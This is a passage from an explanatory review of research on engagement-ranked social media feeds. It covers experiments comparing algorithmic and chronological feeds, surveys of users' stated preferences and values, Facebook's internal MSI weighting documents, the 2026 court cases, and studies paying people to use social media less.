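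where λ is a weight that the platform chooses. In an invented example, λ is 0.5. A typical user, with θ = 0.12, writes a post that a reader has a 4 percent chance of engaging with, and it scores 0.0424. One of the highly responsive users, with θ = 2.36, writes a post with only a 2 percent chance, and it scores 0.0436. The second post ranks higher although the reader is half as likely to engage with it, because a like would bring its author back. The reader would have no way of knowing that this was the reason she saw it.

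The experiment is relevant to the assumption in Immorlica and colleagues' model that creators compete for engagement. Most users changed their behaviour very little when they got more engagement, but some changed a lot. That may be enough to matter if the users who respond also write much of what others read. The researchers counted tweets but didn't analyse their content, so the results can't show whether people who received more likes wrote better posts, angrier ones, or the same kind as before.

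### What these experiments cannot isolate

A comparison between an algorithmic and a chronological feed tests several changes at once, though people often treat it as a test of ranking by engagement. On X, switching to the algorithmic feed brought in strangers' posts, removed some posts by followed accounts and reordered the rest. The score determined much of this, but so did the retrieval stage and X's many rules about what to show. To isolate the effect of the objective, an experimenter would have to keep the same candidate posts and rules and change only what the score rewards. Researchers came closer to this when they moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down within X's algorithmic feed, and doing so changed affective polarisation.

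The chronological feed is also an odd baseline. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* points out that people build their lists of friends, groups and pages expecting a ranker to sort through them. Without one, they get every comment by every friend, and the people who post most often dominate the feed. A bad chronological feed on Facebook in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about how people would fare on a platform that had been chronological from the start, where they might have followed fewer accounts.

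A larger gap is that these experiments change only the participants' feeds. When Guess and colleagues changed a participant's feed, her friends kept theirs, and the people whose posts she read went on writing for an audience that Facebook's algorithm selected. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that such a study therefore misses any effect of ranking on what people choose to post. Clementson's main argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) is that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read, even if it never changes readers' opinions. The argument is plausible, and the toxicity experiment offers a little support for it, since people who saw less abuse wrote less of it. But Clementson's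 paper is a commentary and does not measure how much the supply has changed.

The Twitter experiment shows why results for individuals can't simply be scaled up. Boosting one user's tweets by a factor of 16 wins her more attention, but boosting everybody's by 16 leaves the order of every feed unchanged. Experiments on opinions could instead understate the total effect, because people influence each other. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would detect, after allowing for longer exposure and for the effect on friends and family. He calls the estimate rough, and other evidence makes him doubt that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation. That rise began about 20 years before social media did, and between 1996 and 2012 it was steepest among the groups least likely to be online.

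To measure effects on a whole network, an experiment would have to change the feed for entire communities of people who mostly read each other, and compare them with communities that kept the old feed. A platform could do this far more easily than outsiders, who can pay a few thousand scattered volunteers to switch feeds but can't change what those volunteers' friends see.

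## What comparisons of feeds with users' stated wishes show

Experiments that switch people between feeds measure what people do and believe afterwards, but not whether they wanted the posts they saw. Other researchers have asked users about particular posts or about their values in general, and compared the answers with what a ranker chose. If engagement is a good guide to what people want, a ranker that uses it should choose posts that fit those answers better than the newest posts do.

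### Rating the algorithm's tweets one by one

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them before the survey. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order. Some took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 sets of answers.

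Participants said which emotions each tweet expressed and which it made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was attacking the other side and whether the tweet had changed how they felt about the left and the right. They then stated their preferences by answering yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

Milli and colleagues averaged each person's answers for each list and subtracted the chronological average from the algorithmic one. They then averaged these differences across participants and divided by the standard deviation of participants' chronological averages. On this scale, an effect of 0.47 is a move from the 50th percentile of chronological feeds to about the 68th.

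| Participants' judgement | Effect of the algorithm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
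| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Among the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent attacked the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, since companies tend to keep ranking algorithms that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

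Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 45 studies. They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, a result chance would produce only about once in 200 studies. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. By that measure, users favoured the algorithm much more clearly than they did when asked.

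For tweets in general, the algorithm did a little better than no ranking at all, so the result does not support the broader claim that people don't want what engagement ranking gives them. The participants were younger than American Twitter users as a whole, and 56 percent were Democrats, compared with 43 percent in a national survey. They rated all of the first ten tweets in each list, whereas someone using Twitter would scroll past many of them.

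### Sorting the same tweets by what people said

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person had already rated, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's, and its tweets were less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two feeds.

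Engagement ranking had increased readers' contact with the other political side, so it had not created an echo chamber of this kind. In the chronological feed, 48 percent of political tweets came from the reader's own side and 11 percent from the other. In the algorithm's feed, the shares were 50 and 16 percent. Many of the additional tweets from the other side were probably unwelcome, and a feed ranked by people's answers would reduce that contact again.

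The result conflicts with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. They found that engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it.

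The researchers also tried a version that broke ties by ranking hostile tweets lower. Suppose a reader says yes to 12 of 18 tweets, and three of those 12 attack political opponents. Choosing ten of the 12 at random keeps 2.5 hostile tweets on average. Dropping hostile tweets first keeps only one, and the reader still gets ten tweets she said she wanted. In the real data, this version greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. It works because "yes" is a coarse answer that leaves many tweets tied. The researchers chose the tie-breaking rule, so a platform that adopted it would be adding its own judgement to what users had said.

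This part of the study was exploratory and drew on a small set of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Readers might welcome polite tweets from opponents if a platform found some among the millions available. The test also used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict answers for posts the user had never rated, and would sometimes be wrong.

### Comparing users' values with what X promotes

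Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about general values instead of particular posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For you" feed and posts from the accounts they followed. Participants completed a survey on the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which include caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

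The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly each value was associated with the algorithm's promoting a post by a followed account into "For you". This gave every value an amplification coefficient, positive if the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed it and negative if it tended to leave them out. They then compared the order of these coefficients with the order of each person's own values, using Spearman's rank correlation:

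ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of values. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table applies the formula to five of the 19 values. The coefficients come from the study, but the user is invented.

| Value | Coefficient | Rank by coefficient | User's own rank | Squared difference |
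|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule conformity | 0.023 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Societal security | 0.021 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tradition | 0.017 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Preservation of nature | −0.003 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Caring | −0.012 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/120 = −0.4. The user's ranking matches the algorithm's on security, but the algorithm promotes conformity, which she ranks last, and demotes caring, which she ranks second.

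The average correlation across all participants and all 19 values was −0.150, with −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. Before any ranking, the values in posts by followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with users' own values, and this didn't differ by party. People had therefore chosen accounts that roughly shared their values, and the algorithm tended to select against those values. A preregistered replication also found a gap between the parties, but the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037, compared with −0.199 for Democrats. The evidence for a party gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that X's algorithm works against Republicans' values at all.

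These correlations are weak, and −0.229 is much closer to 0 (no relation) than to −1 (a complete reversal). That figure also describes how the algorithm chose among posts by followed accounts, not the finished feed. Those posts already leaned towards the user's values, so a feed chosen slightly against those values could still lean towards them overall.

There also appears to be one coefficient per value for the whole algorithm, rather than a separate set for each user. If so, the party gap doesn't show that X treated Democrats differently. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and conformity and held back posts about caring and nature, so anyone who ranks caring and nature high would get a negative score, and Democrats may rank them high more often. This would fit the finding by Gauthier and colleagues that X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts for users of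 both parties.

### Why replies differ from likes

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation by repeating the comparison with the values in posts that users liked, reposted or replied to in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
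| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| The algorithm's choices | −0.229 | −0.041 |

A like or a repost usually signals approval, and a repost also shows the post to the user's followers. Replies, however, are often objections. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats argue with posts that offend their values and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts, which draw more replies. Replies were only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, but X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so replies could still affect the ranking substantially.

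The researchers had value scores for 961 actions by 149 people. If the 6.8 percent refers to those actions, the row for replies depends on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. A sample that small can suggest a loop of this kind but can't establish one.

The study is also observational. The researchers recorded what X showed people and what people did, without changing the feed or the weights for anyone. They write that future work must test the proposed loop causally. Epstein made the same point in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the party gap might exist because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are readier to answer posts they disagree with, but he declined to choose between these explanations. To test the loop, X could lower the weight of replies for a random group of users and see whether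 the posts they get become closer to their values.

The study's table suggests that people more readily like and repost what they find agreeable than what they object to, and likes and reposts made up most of the engagement. Some accounts of the study go further than its data. For example, Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that people engage more readily with posts they object to than with posts they find agreeable.

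A negative correlation between a feed's ranking and someone's values doesn't show that she dislikes the posts, either. A person who ranks the preservation of nature first may use X to follow football, and not mind that it shows her no posts about nature. Milli and colleagues asked users about the tweets themselves and found that they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The two studies used data from different years, but their results could both be true of the same feed. The value-based re-ranking tool in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement order, but users' values could differ from what engages them without either being a mistake.

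### News feeds that young adults design

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied how 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 trade one aim against another, which a rating of one tweet or a list of values doesn't show. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but their reactions in the first task showed no such preference.

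That result partly follows from how the researchers chose the participants. They wanted to interview people whose wishes and behaviour differed, so they left out four who showed no gap. Another 34 did show one, but the test for a gap was easy to meet. Participants met it if they reacted to a kind of low-quality content and then gave that kind one coin at most. Someone who spread the ten coins evenly over the eight posts would give most posts exactly one. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is, and its main value is in the interviews.

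In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for an invented user: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. The participant named the values that should guide the feed, then arranged 15 posts and could remove some. Kim and colleagues also sorted the same posts by the total engagement each had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this engagement feed less than random orderings did, and placed more trustworthy sources near the top.

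Eleven participants mentioned accuracy, nine wanted informative posts, seven wanted relevant ones and five wanted entertainment. Many also wanted a balance of views. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Another hesitated over a post that was factually accurate but stirred up hostility between the parties. Participants moved posts up if the invented user's friends had liked them. They judged the list as a whole, which a ranker that scores each item separately cannot do.

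Four participants produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so deliberately, because they approached the task as a company that wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and chose attention-grabbing posts by mistake. Any survey that asks only whether someone wants a particular post has the same problem, because people who sincerely want accurate news may not recognise it.

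Kim and colleagues also found that the participants' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did. They take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not produce echo chambers. This is weak evidence against Milli and colleagues' finding, because the researchers had balanced the 15 posts and participants were choosing for an imaginary 18-year-old. People may recommend opposing views to someone else and still say they don't want a real opponent's tweet in their own feed.

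Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become "value echo chambers", which he called scary. He guessed that many people want to see a diverse set of posts, but said he had no data on this.

### How much weight the answers can bear

People may tell researchers what they think they ought to want. The survey by Milli and colleagues asked participants how angry each tweet was and whether it attacked political opponents, which could have reminded them that they disapprove of such tweets. But people who only wanted to look good would probably have rejected attacks on either side. Re-sorting the tweets by participants' stated preferences removed attacks on their own side and kept attacks on the other, so the answers seem to reflect real partisan preferences more than a wish to look good.

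Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure by not labelling any posts as low-quality and by having participants design feeds for invented users. This makes it easier to be frank about one's own habits, but a person who has just named the values of an ideal feed is unlikely to fill it with gossip. The researchers reply that true preferences may be impossible to ascertain, and that answers given after some thought approximate them better than behaviour does. As a check, they compared the coins with the feeds that participants designed, and found that the coins matched those feeds better than they matched the engagement feed. This is evidence that the two tasks, which both gave people time to think, produce consistent answers, but it doesn't show that either task predicts what people would be glad to have read.

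When users say what they want from a feed, some describe what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on these ideal preferences with recommendations based on what people actually want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. With the recommendations based on their ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. So an aspirational answer can carry information that a click doesn't, even when it predicts the click poorly. But it leaves out some enjoyment that a person may also reasonably care about.

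Users' answers may change from day to day. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. In Milli and colleagues' study, 447 people answered the survey more than once, but each time about the tweets then in their feeds, so we can't tell whether they would rate the same tweet the same way twice. Still, random changes of mind can't easily explain the main results, because they would blur the difference between two feeds rather than make people consistently prefer the chronological feed's political tweets.

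Labels made by a language model add another source of error. Milli and colleagues used readers' judgements for their main results, and got similar results when they repeated the analysis of the tweets' content with labels from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. They argue that this similarity is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Readers may misjudge an author's mood, and the model saw only the text, without pictures or links.

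Epstein and colleagues depend more heavily on a model, because it scored every post on all 19 values. They had validated their method against human annotators and designed it to allow for disagreement about what a post expresses. Random mistakes would mostly push their correlations towards zero, and the positive correlation between users' values and the accounts they follow suggests that the labels capture something real. A consistent mistake would be more serious. If the model labelled every post about crime as supporting rule conformity, and crime stories spread well for other reasons, X would seem to promote conformity, and a replication with the same model would repeat the mistake.

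## What internal company documents show

A company's engineers know what its ranker rewards because they set the weights, while outside researchers have to infer it from the feeds the ranker produces. Engineers can also change only one weight for a random group of users, whereas algorithmic and chronological feeds differ in more than one weight. Companies publish few of the many such tests they run. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's tests comes from documents that an employee, Frances Haugen, copied before she left in 2021. The best-documented case is a change to the News Feed in January 2018.

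### Two reasons for the 2018 change

Facebook announced the change as a way to improve users' lives. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would prioritize posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that found passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

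The documents show a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the number of posts people wrote themselves had been falling for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), reports that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company never really found out why the numbers had fallen, though its teams suspected the cause was too much video and other professional content.

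The two reasons are compatible because, as an employee said in a training video, people may leave an app that is bad for them. But each requires a different measure of success. More comments would satisfy anyone worried about falling activity, even if most of the new ones were insults.

### How Facebook chose the points

The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 on how staff chose the measure's weights in a little over a month. The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who had responded to them than about the type of response.

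Staff also predicted how many more posts people would write if they got more feedback, using experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments. So the weights partly reflected how a response affected the person who received it, much as in the formula Mummalaneni and colleagues later proposed for Twitter. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that Facebook did not appear to have asked people about the content of posts or comments.

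These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same scale except for invitations, where they list 5 points for a reply and 30 for a significant RSVP.

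In an invented example, a friend's holiday photograph gets 40 likes and two long comments from friends. If the multiplier for friends is 1, it scores 40 + 60 = 100 points. An article about immigration gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 12 long comments, all between strangers. With a multiplier of 0.3 for strangers, it scores (10 + 50 + 360) × 0.3 = 126 points, 108 of them from the comments. A long enough argument between strangers can therefore outscore a post shared among friends, despite the much lower multiplier.

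Facebook used these points to measure how well the News Feed was doing, and designed the ranking to produce as many of them as possible. The ranking score had many more inputs. Every time a user refreshed their feed, Facebook added up these inputs into a single score for each post, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

In 2019 a data scientist discovered that this score had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could halve its score. That would move a post with 400 points far down the feed, but one with a billion would still have 500 million and stay at the top. Some weights were also far higher than those in the table. The weight for live video could reach 600 times the normal level, until Facebook capped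 it at 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

### What publishers, parties and staff reported

The change worked at first by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. Both reports could be correct if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

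That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. The list had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

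Facebook's staff checked part of his complaint. In a November 2018 memo, an employee reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The employee also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't prove that the negative comments caused the clicks, because a provocative headline can attract both. But a ranker that rewards comments and clicks will favour such a headline either way.

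Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are politicians' own accounts, and it is easier for them to blame Facebook than to admit they wanted to attack their opponents. Still, the accounts support the assumption in Immorlica and colleagues' model that people who make content adapt it to the score. Experiments that change only a few users' feeds miss this effect.

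"Is Ranking Good?", an employee's presentation from May 2018, describes another slow effect. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote its argument that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding a friend whose posts one doesn't want to read, because the ranker will hide them. A friend request then no longer means "I care about you". The employee also wrote that usage drops at once wherever Facebook turns ranking off, though long friend lists full of near-strangers could explain some of that drop. Other employees disagreed in comments.

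In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, Facebook rejected the broader conclusion that its algorithm divides societies. The company pointed out that American polarisation began rising decades before social media, that it has fallen in some countries where social media is popular, and that polarising posts also circulate on messaging apps with no ranking. These are good arguments against calling Facebook the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address its own researchers' narrower charge that the 2018 change gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. Facebook also acknowledged in the memo that the change made users more likely to see posts by relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

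### From five points for anger to none

Facebook added five reaction emojis to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus report how the weights of these reactions changed, while a like was always worth 1.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed a stronger feeling, but the score did not record what the feeling was. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" when they disliked something, although this made Facebook show them more posts of the same kind.

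Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when all five emojis had the same weight, and Reason noted that people used "love" far more. Facebook's totals support these criticisms. A 2020 company document lists 429 million angry reactions a week, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji and one per like, anger would add only 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes.

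Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. A weight on angry reactions that added little to the total could therefore add a lot to the scores of posts the company was trying to demote. Staff proposed that year to give the emojis different values, but managers rejected the proposal at the last minute. One employee noted that anger is a basic human emotion, and another that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

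The case for cutting the weight of angry reactions became stronger when further research showed that people consistently disliked getting them on their own posts. The data did not determine the exact weight, however. Metz quotes a July 2020 document showing that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. No outside experiment has produced such direct evidence about an engagement weight. But the article doesn't report how large the reductions were. Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" that September and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to manipulate the system. The angry reaction was already down to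 1.5 points, so removing it alone is unlikely to have made a large difference.

### Counting what other people would do with a post

The 2018 formula also included a part that staff called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in someone's feed if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader has a 1 percent chance of writing a long comment on a rumour about vaccines, and that Facebook expects people further down the chain to write 0.2 long comments if it shows her the rumour. If each long comment is worth 30 points, her own likely reaction adds 0.3 to the score and other people's adds 6, so the rumour would rank high in her feed almost entirely because of how other people are expected to react.

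In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Later tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, then proposed extending it to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but said Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

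A year later, in written answers to US senators, Facebook (2021) stated that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's memo describes a change that reduced problematic content but might also reduce engagement. Facebook's answer does not cover that case.

Limiting the fix to civic and health posts also required software that could recognise them. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, employees wrote that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. They planned to remove downstream predictions for all content there, and to compare this with slowing fast-moving reshares and with demoting posts reshared twice or more. The test would cover 4 percent of users in most of the highest-risk countries for a month, with 1 percent as a comparison group. They considered such general rules easier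 to defend than judgements about individual posts. The document is a plan and gives no results.

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive topics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook later demoted news as well. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), an outside study, examined the result.

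### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would judge bad, and demoted those posts. The New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports the results from an internal summary.

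The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. In its summary, the team called the results good except for this drop in "sessions", which had led it to try something else. The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook adopted it.

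The test shows that a platform can predict users' considered judgements and rank by them. The first version of the demotion reduced engagement, but a weaker version did not. The article doesn't say how far sessions fell, so readers can't judge how much engagement Facebook would have lost by keeping the first version.

The fall in visits was not obviously good for users, either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, fewer visits would suggest that the feed had become less valuable to users, but people who open Facebook out of habit may just have had fewer quarrels to return to. The survey question was also about the world rather than the reader, and someone can enjoy a post that she thinks other people would be better off not seeing.

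Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who talked to the Times had no power over such decisions.

The same article describes an emergency change a few days after the US election of November 2020. Facebook gave more weight to its secret scores for the quality of news publishers, which made CNN and NPR more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, who oversaw the clean-up of the platform, said the company had always meant it to be temporary. The change came during Guess and colleagues' three-month experiment, so for part of that time they were probably comparing the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that gave more weight than usual to publisher quality.

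### What Haugen's documents leave out

Haugen worked on civic integrity and copied documents because the company's choices alarmed her, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage*. A colleague who wanted to show that ranking helps people might have copied different ones. The Journalist's Resource reports that the collection that reached Harvard has more than 800 documents in roughly 20,000 images. Many are screenshots of employees' conversations on an internal discussion board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*, so a post may record one person's opinion that other employees dispute in the replies.

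Haugen's selection of documents limits some claims more than others. One authentic table is enough to establish that an angry reaction was worth five likes. But her collection can't show how often Facebook accepted a safety proposal that lowered engagement, because she had no reason to copy a representative sample of its decisions.

It is hard to tell what context the documents are missing. The Journal and CNN give different values for a reply to an invitation, and it isn't clear whether one is mistaken or they used documents from different dates. Gizmodo published a set of ranking documents but left out two parts of a series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. The descriptions of internal tests also omit most of what a published experiment would report, such as the number of users, the size of the effects and the margin of error. Facebook could supply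 all of this, but its spokespeople have mostly responded with statements about its intentions.

### The trials of 2026

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, and each side can supply context in court that the other leaves out. But lawyers choose their exhibits to win, so these documents are no more representative than Haugen's. The American cases over social media and young people have so far produced more findings about harm than about what rankers reward.

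A woman now aged 20 sued in Los Angeles over her childhood use of Instagram and YouTube. Her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms can together make a product defective when a company tunes them to maximise children's engagement (Thubron, *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial*). They focused on the design because Section 230, a US law, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. Meta and Google blamed her family life and the pandemic.

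On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of known risks. It awarded $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jurors were not unanimous. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta said that no single app explains teenagers' mental health, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The verdict covers the design as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much of the harm came from the ranking score and how much from autoplay or endless scrolling. Snapchat's owner and TikTok settled before the trial, so the jury made no finding about their algorithms.

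A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety and exposing children to harm. The state alleged that Meta had put engagement ahead of internal warnings, but the jury's verdict was that Meta had violated consumer protection law.

In August Meta settled a federal case in Oakland, where states had accused it of hiding harms to young people. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports up to $16.8 billion and 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports $17.1 billion and 29 states. Meta also agreed to new child-safety measures. The settlement ended the trial, so the states' claims about how Meta designed its platforms remain allegations.

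## What studies of users' welfare show

The average person with internet access spends about two and a half hours a day on social media. The simplest explanation is that people get a lot out of it, since nobody makes them use it. Economists reason this way about most products, and a company that ranks by viewing time relies on the same reasoning. Researchers have tested this explanation by paying people to use social media less or quit, and by asking how much money they would want to do so.

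### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as habit combined with a self-control problem. Habit means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more later. A self-control problem means that the person uses it more than they would have chosen in advance. In the spring of 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

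To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the apps over three weeks, up to $150. This came to about $2.50 for each hour given up. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, so much of that time was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. But when they learned of the payments three weeks ahead, they hardly cut down before the payments began, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn.

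The researchers measured self-control by letting 60 percent of participants set daily limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Participants were not paid to set limits, but in the last weeks of the study 78 percent of them still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use. The option to set limits lowered use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People who used their phones as much as they wanted would have no reason to set such limits.

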